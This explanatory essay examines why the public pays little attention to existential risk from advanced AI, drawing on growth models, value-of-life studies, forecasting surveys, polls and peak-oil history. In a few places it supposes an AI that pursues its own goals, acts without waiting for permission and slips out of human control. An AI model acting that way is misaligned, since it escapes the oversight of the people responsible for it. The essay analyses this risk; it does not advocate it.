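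Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely depends on the total risk over all future years. Even a constant risk of 0.1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and eventually makes catastrophe certain. Halting technological progress would therefore not save a civilisation that already has dangerous technology. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. If γ is below 1, the yearly risk settles at a constant level. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the yearly risk falls, but too slowly for the total to stay finite, so catastrophe is still certain eventually.

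Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation that could start in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set γ at 1.5 and the risk today at about 0.1% a year. In the simulation, the risk peaks about 25 years from now at just under 0.2% a year, and humanity's chance of surviving from today on is about 65%. Jumping ahead ten years in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would spend less time in the dangerous period.

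In this simulation, the optimal choice for society is to give up nothing for safety today. Sacrificing 1% of consumption would lower the yearly risk by only about 2%, from 0.1% to 0.098%, and people are not yet rich enough for that to be worth the lost consumption. Giving existential risk a low priority could therefore be a sound choice for now, even though the danger is real. But the result depends partly on the assumption that the first safety measures are not extremely effective for the money spent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it a potentially unappealing feature of the model and note that society should start spending at once if they were.

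### Technology, foresight and coordination

The argument assumes that money can buy safety. In the model, β must exceed α, which means that a society could always lower its risk by holding consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. If no amount of money could control an AI more capable than people, this assumption would fail and wealth would not help. In a 2020 version of the paper, Aschenbrenner accepted that an eventual catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research has rapidly diminishing returns.

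The effect of growth on risk also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist, so the sooner a society grows rich enough to control them, the lower the total risk. If the danger lies mainly in the first attempt to build a very capable AI, the safest course is to stop before that attempt, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth could then raise or lower the total risk. The abstract of a newer version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), refers to a risk-minimising rate of technological growth, which they expect to be above zero and possibly high. Growth faster than that would trade safety for consumption.

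Wealth may also rise too slowly to matter. If consumption grows by 2% a year, it is 22% higher after ten years, which in the example with γ = 2 would raise the value of survival only from 4 to 5.1. A decade of growth would not make a society that gives little thought to a danger today much more willing to pay for protection, and a danger from AI could develop faster than that.

The planner in these models knows how much risk each technology carries, but real societies often learn this late. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the Kuznets curve to advanced AI and warns that an AI's values may become fixed before people realise that growth is raising the risk. People might then underestimate the danger until it was too late to reduce it, however much they were willing to spend.

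The model also has only one planner, while the real world has many governments and companies. One objection in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an earlier draft, was that countries may develop dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, no matter how rich they are. Two rich rivals could each value survival very highly and still race, because stopping alone would leave the other with the technology.

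Franzen and Meyer cite studies in which regional air and water pollution rose and then fell as countries got richer, as the Kuznets curve predicts, while carbon dioxide emissions kept rising with income. A city that cleans up its own air gets most of the benefit, but a country that cuts its carbon dioxide emissions shares the benefit with the whole world. Reducing existential risk also benefits the whole world, so the evidence from regional pollution is a poor guide to whether countries will do more about it as they get richer.

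### How much more richer societies spend

Researchers can test the theory by measuring how the value of life changes with income. An income elasticity of 1 means the value of life rises in proportion to income, so people would pay the same share of their income for a given cut in risk as they grow richer. The example with γ = 2 implies an elasticity of about 2.25 at today's consumption, compared with 1.25 under logarithmic utility and 1 when γ is 0.75.

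Estimates of how fast the value of life rises with income differ widely. Jones cites a 2003 review that compared many studies and put the elasticity below 1, which would mean that richer people spend a smaller share of their income on safety. He also cites two studies, from 2000 and 2004, that looked at changes over time and found the value of life rising about twice as fast as income. These are more relevant to what happens as a society grows richer, but there are only two of them. In *Heterogeneity in the Value of Life*, Aldy and Smyth attribute part of the variation between estimates to differences in how researchers measure income.

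Actual spending on health fits the theory better. All 16 rich countries with figures for both years spent a larger share of national income on health in 2010 than in 1971. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007, and its share in a group of eight rich countries rose from 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. Between 1960 and 2007, American death rates fell by 1.2% a year while health spending rose by 4.1% a year, so β was at most about 0.3. The share going to safety should then rise if γ is above 1.3. Many estimates of γ are higher, though a few studies put it below 1.

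Health is only a rough stand-in for safety, as Jones acknowledges, because it includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer roads. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research on alternative energy is another sign of a shift towards safety, although companies also do such research to make energy cheaper.

Evidence from health may not carry over to extinction. A patient who pays for an operation gets the benefit, whereas someone who pays to reduce the risk of extinction gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of world output. They think this figure greatly understates the spending, because it omits the cost of regulation and of measures against smaller disasters that also help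 prevent larger ones.

### Valuing safety without noticing the danger

The models describe what a well-informed society would choose, and leave out newspapers, elections and opinion polls. Governments can spend more on safety as incomes rise without most voters thinking about it, as they do on aircraft inspections. The economic theory is therefore compatible with 1% of respondents naming AI in Gallup's open question. It would also be compatible with people giving AI much more attention but still refusing to pay for safety because they thought the proposed measures would not work.

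Even a danger that everybody notices can receive much less money than such calculations would justify. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* reports an estimate from early in the COVID-19 pandemic that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of a year's national income to avoid the expected deaths. The country spent about 4% on reducing the harm. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because no available policy could have prevented every death, but they show how large the shortfall can be.

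If people doubt a danger, the value they place on survival may hardly affect how much they would spend to reduce it. The share of consumption they would give up depends on that value multiplied by the cut in risk they expect. In the example with γ = 2, a person with half of today's consumption who expects a safety measure to cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would pay 0.15% of their consumption for it. A person four times as rich who expects a cut only a tenth as large would pay 0.09%. Someone who is sure that nobody will ever build an AI more capable than humans would expect no cut, and so would pay nothing at any income.

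## Disbelief that advanced AI will be built

People who doubt that anyone will build an AI more capable than humans have little reason to worry about one, even if they accept that it could be deadly. A contributor to *My main predictions on how the AI debate will go*, an online discussion, thought that most people who publicly dismiss the extinction risk don't expect such an AI soon enough to bother with it now. If so, seeing one arrive could greatly change public opinion. The history of AI research gave people good reasons for doubt, but polls suggest that flat disbelief is not common enough to support this explanation.

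### How doubt about arrival shrinks the danger

The danger that a person sees in advanced AI is the product of two chances:

chance of an AI catastrophe = chance that advanced AI arrives × chance that it then causes a catastrophe

Only arrival within the period that a person cares about counts. That might be ten years for one person and their grandchildren's lifetimes for another. Here are two people with made-up estimates:

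| | Advanced AI arrives | It then causes a catastrophe | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Believer | 80% | 10% | 8% |

The believer sees eight times as much danger as the doubter, even though they agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and how likely an advanced AI would be to cause one.

Doubt that advanced AI will be built also limits how dangerous people can consistently think it is. Someone who gives it a 10% chance of being built cannot consistently put the chance that it will kill everyone above 10%, even if they become certain that it would do so once built. Arguments about whether machines would share human goals, which took up much of the early writing on unfriendly AI, could therefore do little to alarm doubters. Anyone who expects civilisation to fail first will also think advanced AI is unlikely to be built.

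The two chances may not be independent. If advanced AI comes early, researchers will have had less time to learn how to control it, so news of faster progress might reasonably raise estimates of both.

Doubt of this size also does not justify ignoring the danger. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Doubters who pay no attention must either think the chance that advanced AI will be built is far below 10% or treat small chances as zero.

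### Where the doubt came from

AI researchers have made bold predictions since their field began. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was about thirty years too early. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, blames such predictions partly on vague theory and partly on the temptation to exploit the excitement around AI. According to the linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy and three colleagues chose the field's name in 1955 to unite a varied summer project and appeal to a funder.

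Funders eventually lost patience. The British Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research, and in 1973 he reported that its discoveries had not had the impact researchers had promised. He argued that methods for solving toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. The council then sharply cut its support for AI.

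Funding returned around 1980 for expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing infections. These programs were expensive to maintain and failed on cases the rules did not cover. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and funding stayed low into the early 1990s. Researchers call such slumps AI winters. Many who lived through one avoided talking about human-level AI, because they might lose their grants after another round of broken promises. The public therefore heard little about the possibility from the people who knew the field best.

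People also tend to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Chess seemed to require deep thought until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Many people then called it mere calculation. They had a point, since Deep Blue could only play chess. But someone who reclassifies every achievement this way will never see machines as getting closer to human intelligence, however much the machines can do.

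Science fiction made the idea of advanced AI familiar and also easy to dismiss. Bender argues that scientists who talk about thinking machines are drawing on their audience's knowledge of fiction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debate to the novels and essays of Vernor Vinge, who in the early 1990s described machines that rapidly become superintelligent. They call it a scandal that this dream still shapes discussion. Their complaint is fair to make about people who take their forecasts from novels, but an idea's origin in fiction is no evidence against it; Jules Verne wrote about a voyage to the Moon a century before NASA sent people there.

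Some prominent experts encouraged the doubt. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison suggests that the problem is remote and that people could deal with it once it came closer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that AI research was more like a plan to move everyone to Mars without working out what they would breathe. Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, later argued that AI was not an existential threat. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) replied that Shermer had misunderstood the problems that safety researchers work on.

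Surveys of AI experts once gave some support to disbelief that advanced AI will be built. Experts in a 2014 survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040–2050, and those in a 2016 survey gave a 50% chance by 2061. Someone who cared mainly about the next twenty years could then reasonably have put the chance of its arrival in that period well below half.

Those surveys are now out of date. As of late 2026, some specialist forecasters expect AI to outdo top human experts at nearly every task by about 2028. Leading sceptics of such forecasts no longer deny that AI will keep improving quickly. They mainly dispute how well it will handle open-ended work and how fast society will change as a result.

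### What the public expects

The American public was less sceptical than the experts. The 2018 survey behind GovAI's findings on income also asked 2,000 Americans about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, according to *High-level machine intelligence*. When the researchers combined the answers using the same method as for the experts surveyed in 2016, the public's forecast reached 50% in 2026, thirty-five years before the experts' did. People with degrees in computer science or engineering were only a little more cautious than everyone else.

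The experts had been asked about a stricter standard, machines better than all humans at all tasks, but the researchers doubted that this explained the gap between expert and public forecasts. In an earlier pilot survey, the researchers had asked Americans about AI as intelligent as an average person, and the median forecast was still a 44% chance by 2027.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the old complaint that people didn't worry about advanced AI because they didn't believe it would be built. In 2016, experts put the chance that such machines would turn out extremely badly, possibly causing human extinction, at 9% on average. A typical American who accepted that figure and multiplied it by their own 54% estimate that the machines would be built would have put the chance of disaster within a decade at about 5%.

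But few people are likely to have done this calculation, and the 54% may not reflect a firm belief. People often give an answer near 50% when they have no idea how likely something is. As an example of what such a machine could do, the survey described asking the subtle common-sense questions that a travel agent would ask, which does little to suggest a machine that could overpower humanity.

YouGov, which has tracked expectations for longer than almost anyone else, asked Americans 11 times between January 2021 and December 2025 which statement about robots they most agreed with. They could answer that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that robots will be able to become so in the future, that they never will, none of these, or that they didn't know (Our World in Data, *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future*, 2026). Each round surveyed between 1,001 and 1,085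 adults. The rounds are comparable because the wording stayed the same, but "robots" may make people think of machines with metal bodies, and "in the future" could mean next year or centuries from now. In a 2023 British version of the tracker, 50% expected robots to be able to surpass humans and 19% said they would not, according to TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023).

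In other polls, more than half of Americans also say that AI will match human intelligence or already does. Public First, a polling and research company, found that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost the same share as a year earlier. In a recent YouGov survey, 33% of Americans said that AI already thinks better than the average person, and another 25% said it thinks about as well.

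In an October 2025 YouGov survey reported by Android Central, 61% of Americans said AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, yet 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can. At least a quarter of respondents must have given both answers. They may expect machines to match people without overtaking them, or they may not count performing tasks as intelligence, much as people stopped treating chess as a sign of it. Either way, they could underestimate the danger, because a machine that can do every intellectual task as well as a person could also work much faster and run in thousands of copies.

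*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that the Swedish public considered transformative developments in AI unlikely, and warned that this could lead to too little investment in safety. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later, though the link was weak. Evidence from other countries is scarce. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found almost nothing on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across many fields as people can.

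Disbelief therefore probably lowers concern in a large minority of people, or in a majority when the question is whether machines will surpass humans. It cannot explain why only 1% of Americans give Gallup an answer about technology, because far more than 1% expect advanced AI.

### Experiments that told people advanced AI was near

If people worry little about advanced AI because they doubt it will arrive, convincing them that it is near should make them worry more. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came close to testing this in a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults (*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, UC Merced, 2025). Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth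 group read no forecast.

Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were somewhat more concerned about unemployment than the group that read none, but they wanted much the same policies.

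Taken separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers found the distant date more credible, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Readers hardly changed their own estimates of when machines would take over jobs, so most of them evidently did not accept the early dates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short text cannot persuade people to expect advanced AI soon, but we can learn little from it about what would happen if they did.

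The forecasts also concerned jobs rather than survival. People may think that they would find other work or that governments would help, but neither is possible after extinction. Pessimism about jobs is common even without a forecast. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work, although most people knew little about AI.

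Results like Menon and Zhang's are hard to interpret because a single text may be too weak to change anyone's mind about anything. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) checks for this by including a "Doomsday" group that reads articles about severe, large-scale risks, alongside groups that read about AI in more or less human terms. All participants answer questions before and after reading. If even the Doomsday articles left opinions unchanged, the method would not be sensitive enough to detect subtler effects.

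A longer and more personal case can change minds, at least among people who choose to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% agreed afterwards that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most.

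The audience was not representative, since its median member already put the risk at 50%, and no comparison group heard a different talk. The question was also about advanced AI "developed unimpeded", which presupposes that it will be developed. The talk therefore seems to have raised people's estimates of how dangerous an advanced AI would be, but not necessarily of how likely one is to be built. Researchers have not yet run an experiment in which they convince a representative group that advanced AI is near and then ask how high its members rank the danger among public issues.

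### The case that low concern is reasonable

A person can expect advanced AI within a few years and still think the risk of extinction is too speculative to put ahead of prices or health care. Nobody can estimate this risk from past cases, and experts' estimates differ widely.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks, read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. But a "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or just over $100 billion in losses, a level of damage that Hurricane Katrina exceeded. The figure also covers people misusing AI as well as AI pursuing goals of its own. Saeri and colleagues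 say their numbers summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, 0.38% is a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000, less than half an American's yearly risk of dying in a road accident. The specialists' 3% is a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,600, roughly three times the road risk. A voter who trusted the superforecasters could reasonably rank other dangers first, but that ranking would be harder to defend for a voter who trusted the specialists.

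Institutions might also slow the effects of AI enough for people to notice and correct problems. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting like a separate species. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. If harmful uses of AI also have to pass through slow organisations, advanced AI could arrive without causing a catastrophe.

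Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to be transformative but think that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They place this view between two others. Many AI executives and, surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics expect superintelligence to overcome any obstacle. Other people treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make technology fit them.

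They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress depend on. AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, but they see a widening gap between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, so the results are evidence only about AI in 2026.

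Kapoor and colleagues give reasons to worry less about sudden extinction, but not to ignore AI. They want institutions to reform, and they want many kinds of defence against AI risks, of which making AI share human goals is only one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

### The reply

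People who think the danger deserves more concern can accept that extinction forecasts are weak, because weak evidence makes an estimate uncertain without making the true chance low. If someone cannot tell whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%, the possibility that it is 3% should still affect what they do. Similarly, past failures to predict when AI would arrive show that researchers were bad at timing, but don't show that machines will never become as capable as predicted.

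The argument that slow institutions will delay advanced AI is strongest for AI that people choose to adopt. A hospital can wait for a trial before it uses a new drug. But a company can use AI to design its next model without asking any regulator or customer, and an AI pursuing its own goals would have no reason to wait for permission. Such an AI would still need electricity, money and probably human help, so institutions would have some chance to stop it. Much of the disagreement is about how much it could do before they stopped it.

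Competition could also weaken institutions just when people need them. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated the race between AI developers and between states as severe a risk as dangerous AI capabilities, because it may lead developers to release unsafe systems.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it wouldn't make the essay wrong.

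Also, only voters who think extinction is unlikely can appeal to the case for low concern. The quarter of voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely but ranked other issues higher need another reason to give AI a low priority, such as thinking that extinction is far off or that no politician could prevent it.

### Who gains from doubt and from alarm

In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum argued that people could promote scepticism about superintelligence for political or commercial ends. He gave the example of the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s encouraged doubt about the science linking smoking to cancer to avoid regulation. Fossil fuel companies later did much the same with climate change.

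Baum thought superintelligence suited this strategy well. Large companies might build it and would have profits to protect, and there was already plenty of honest scepticism for them to amplify. Since nobody had built such a machine, evidence could not easily settle the matter. He also suspected some academics of playing down superintelligence to protect their field from another AI winter.

Baum found only hints of organised doubt in 2018. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and of 45 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence, only two dismissed concern about the risks. He was warning about what could happen, so his argument is not evidence that organised doubt caused the public's indifference.

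Other critics suspect that alarm about AI serves the industry. Saying that a product might end the world makes it seem very powerful, which could attract investors, and strict safety rules could burden small rivals more than large firms. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that talk of superintelligence misdirects public concern and that panic about rogue machines is matched only by utopian hype. The essay followed a United Nations speech in which President Trump told world leaders that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, language that can justify a race as easily as caution.

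The charge fits some speakers better than others. Tobacco companies did not advertise that cigarettes kill, and an AI company that warns of extinction may invite rules that would cost it money. Sinha mentions the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who gave up his job at the AI company Anthropic while warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A company could also stress its product's power when talking to investors and play down the danger when talking to legislators.

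A speaker's motives affect whether people believe claims about advanced AI, but not how likely it is to arrive or to cause a catastrophe. Most of the people who know advanced AI best work for companies that sell it, own shares in those companies, or have built careers on warning about it or dismissing the warnings. Someone who distrusts them all has to judge the danger without expert help, and may decide to wait for visible evidence.

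## Expecting resource depletion, decline or collapse

Some people expect civilisation to run short of energy or materials before anyone can build advanced AI. General pessimism about the future gives people no reason to dismiss AI, and may make its dangers easier to believe. Fatalists, who believe that nothing they do, alone or with others, will change an outcome, could accept the danger completely and still give it no thought.

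### From *The Limits to Growth* to peak oil

Experts have warned many times that resources would run out. The economist William Stanley Jevons worried in the 1860s that Britain would run out of cheap coal, and an American government geologist predicted in 1919 that the country's oil production must soon decline, according to The Fiscal Times' *The Death of Peak Oil*. The best-known modern warning is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Using a computer model that linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources, they concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would end within a hundred years, probably in a sudden decline of population and industry. The forecast allowed for growth until as late as 2072, so it gave little reason to rule out advanced AI.

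The peak-oil movement of the 2000s expected trouble much sooner. Colin Campbell, a veteran oil geologist, founded an association to study the coming peak in world production, and the website The Oil Drum brought the subject to a wider audience from 2005. Robert Hirsch's report to the US Department of Energy that year listed experts who expected the peak between 2007 and 2016. Most of these people thought that the easy deposits would run out and prices would then rise steeply, not that all the oil would be used up.

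Their main tool came from the American geologist M. King Hubbert. He reasoned that production of a finite resource starts at zero, ends at zero, and cannot add up to more than the amount that people can recover. In 1956 he drew the resulting bell-shaped curve by hand. He later based it on an equation:

P = k × Q × (1 − Q/U)

P is production per year, Q is the total produced so far, U is the total that people will ever produce, and k is the early growth rate. At first Q is tiny compared with U, so production grows by about k each year. As Q rises, the part in brackets shrinks and growth slows. Production peaks at kU/4 per year, when half the oil is gone, and then falls as fast as it rose. For example, if U is 200 billion barrels and k is 6%, production peaks at 3 billion barrels a year.

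Hubbert thought that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels of oil in all, which put the peak in 1965. Raising the total to 200 billion delayed the peak only to 1970. Deming (2023) recounts in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* that American production did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels a year, and then fell for 38 years to 1.8 billion. By 2018, however, it had reached 4 billion, because companies had learned to extract oil from shale by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing.

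The weak point was U, which depends on technology and prices as well as geology. Hubbert had seen technology change it on a small scale in Illinois, where oil production peaked twice. The second peak was about four times as high as the first because geologists began a new round of exploration with seismographs in 1937. Deming is strongly hostile to Hubbert and blames his politics for the error, but the Illinois example does not depend on that judgment.

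### How an oil shortage was supposed to stop computing

The writer John Michael Greer applied the peak-oil argument to computers in Resilience's *The end of the Information Age* (2009). He pointed out that information needs physical equipment, and that the internet grew between 1980 and 2005, when energy was unusually cheap. He expected that as energy became scarce, server farms would cost more to run than they earned. Rural areas and poor neighborhoods would lose service, and people would eventually strip the ruined data centers for salvage. Energy Skeptic's *Preservation of Knowledge* adds that computers would be "the first to go" when trade shrinks, because their parts come from hundreds of suppliers in many countries.

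If computing shrinks, AI research presumably shrinks with it. *I’ve Started Saying “The Singularity” Without Irony* describes how the host of the C-Realm Podcast came to this conclusion in 2007. (The singularity is a hypothetical point when machines more intelligent than people make the future unpredictable.) The inventor Ray Kurzweil had forecast human-level AI for the late 2020s, but with oil apparently running short already, another two decades of industrial research seemed hopeless. The financial crash of 2008 looked like confirmation, and the host soon stopped raising the singularity with guests. This is only one person's recollection of how belief in a coming shortage replaced an existing interest in advanced AI.

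Not everyone who took peak oil seriously agreed. *Singularity > Climate Change > Peak Oil* (2010), a blog post, ranked advanced AI as the most serious of the three threats and the last to arrive. In its example, a company replaces a security guard with a robot. The guard drives a pickup truck to work and may fly on holiday, while the robot needs a little electricity and no oil. An oil shortage therefore need not reduce automation. The post also argues that people would notice an oil shortage at once through higher prices, and could adapt by using oil a few percent more efficiently each year.

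Public interest in peak oil rose and faded quickly. The phrase appeared 2.5 times per billion words of English text in 2000 and 160 times in 2008, when oil passed $147 a barrel. On British websites, mentions climbed from about 1,000 in 2004 to 115,000 in 2010, then fell to 42,000 by 2012, although oil was still expensive. *Peak oil will get us first anyway* dates the period of high prices from 2004 to 2014 and attributes the loss of media interest after 2010 to shale oil. The Oil Drum stopped publishing in 2013.

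Even some well-informed people underestimated the change. Econbrowser's *The death of peak oil* (2013) reported hearing no one suggest that Texas would get close to its 1970 production again. Texas passed that level within about five years. American production reached a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, according to EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). That is about 5 billion barrels a year, over 40% more than in 1970.

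Belief in peak oil can explain why some technically minded people ignored AI around 2008, but not why the public did. Schneider-Mayerson's *Peak Oil* studies a subculture of believers that began to grow in 2004 and had tapered off by 2011. In 2011, hardly anyone outside a few research groups and online forums was discussing unfriendly AI. If expecting an oil shortage had been the main obstacle to interest in AI, that interest should have risen as the expectation faded.

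### Why a few more years of growth would be enough

A shortage can prevent advanced AI only if it stops the research before it succeeds. In 2007, even an enthusiast like Kurzweil expected to wait two decades for advanced AI, which left plenty of time for a shortage to stop the research. Some forecasters now expect advanced AI by about 2028. If they are right, a shortage would have to stop the research almost immediately.

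Depletion is usually slower than that. World oil supply was 105.4 million barrels a day in October 2026. If it fell by 3% a year, it would be about 90 million after five years, roughly what the world produced in the early 2010s, and about 78 million after ten. Such a decline would be painful, but the computer industry grew on the oil supply of the early 2010s.

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran caused a faster drop. From March to September 2026, world oil supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). This drop of around 7% is more than two years of decline at 3% would cause, and it happened almost at once. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that Brent crude, the international benchmark, would average $96 a barrel in 2026, up from $69 in 2025. AI kept improving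 rapidly, partly because data centers run on electricity, and oil generates almost none of it in the United States. Gas, coal, nuclear power, hydropower, wind and solar supply 99% of American electricity, according to the same outlook.

A few months of war differ from permanent decline, and people who still make the resource argument have some good points. *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*, an online discussion, objects that many AI forecasts leave out energy. Mines, ships and trucks burn oil, so a severe shortage could interrupt the supply of chips even if data centers kept their power. But *The great energy descent* predicts only that oil production will decline sometime before 2040. If advanced AI is a few years away, the decline could easily come too late to prevent it.

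Companies would also compete for the remaining energy, and AI developers can pay more than most. *Networking in the Long Emergency* quotes the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who would keep the internet powered even if he had to turn off everything else. A government that saw AI as vital to its security might do the same for data centers.

### Whether people who expect the worst stop caring

Far more people expect a worse future than ever worried about peak oil. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports an early 2013 survey of 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fifty-four percent saw at least a 50% chance that "our existing way of life will end" within a century, and 24% saw at least a 50% chance that humans would be wiped out in that time.

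The researchers also asked people whether they agreed with six statements about how to respond. Two expressed what Randle and Eckersley call nihilism, two fundamentalism and two activism. The table compares people who thought extinction fairly unlikely with those who gave it at least an even chance.

| Statement, paraphrased | Extinction below 50% | Extinction 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and our loved ones | 44% | 60% |
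| We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future | 32% | 38% |
| Good and evil are in a final conflict | 29% | 58% |
| We need a return to traditional religious teachings | 31% | 47% |
| We must transform our worldview and way of life | 78% | 77% |
| Hope rests with a growing global movement | 69% | 65% |

The 16-point gap in the first row may overstate how far pessimists withdraw into private life. That statement combines a grim prediction with a response to it, and people who expect extinction will naturally agree with the prediction. The gap is only six points for the second statement, which contains no prediction. Pessimists were also about as likely as everyone else to want society to change. People could agree with all six statements, and many evidently wanted both to look after their families and to transform the world.

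People who thought extinction more likely were also more concerned about global issues in general. The correlation was 0.257, which means differences in expected extinction account for about 7% of the differences in concern. They also had more personal stress (a correlation of 0.151), so part of the link may come from anxious people answering pessimistically in general. The survey listed 23 global issues, from climate change to online bullying, but not AI.

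In an April 2023 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, 30% of adults under 30 thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also twice as likely to be concerned that AI would end the human race (60% against 30%). Young and old people differ in many other ways, but if expecting the end of humanity made people lose interest in particular dangers, the younger group would probably be less concerned about AI than the older one.

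### End-of-the-world beliefs and extreme measures

The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues tested more directly whether people who expect the world to end give up on preventing it. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, they report a survey of 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. Nearly a third believed the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers asked respondents how close the end was, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much control they personally had over it, and whether it would be good or bad.

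Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including unregulated AI), according to Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. Such actions included martial law and, according to IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end*, spending 10% of the country's GDP on the problem.

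In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*, people who thought the world would end soon rated the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action. People who thought humans would cause the end also saw greater risk, while those who expected a divine power to cause it gave less support to prevention. These links remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. People who felt some personal control over the end were more willing to accept dramatic intervention.

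This study is the best available evidence against the idea that pessimism makes people neglect AI, because it included technological risk and measured support for action as well as worry. But only about a fifth of the sample, some 280 people, would have read about technology. The study also shows only a correlation, and someone who already fears AI may expect the world to end for that reason. It doesn't show whether people who expect the world to end would name AI unprompted.

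Researchers were puzzled to find that people who thought the end of the world would be good tolerated more risk but were also more supportive of extreme action against it. Religious belief may weaken the link between expecting the end and fearing it. In two studies in *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016), people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting humanity's end, perhaps because they did not expect their own existence to end with it.

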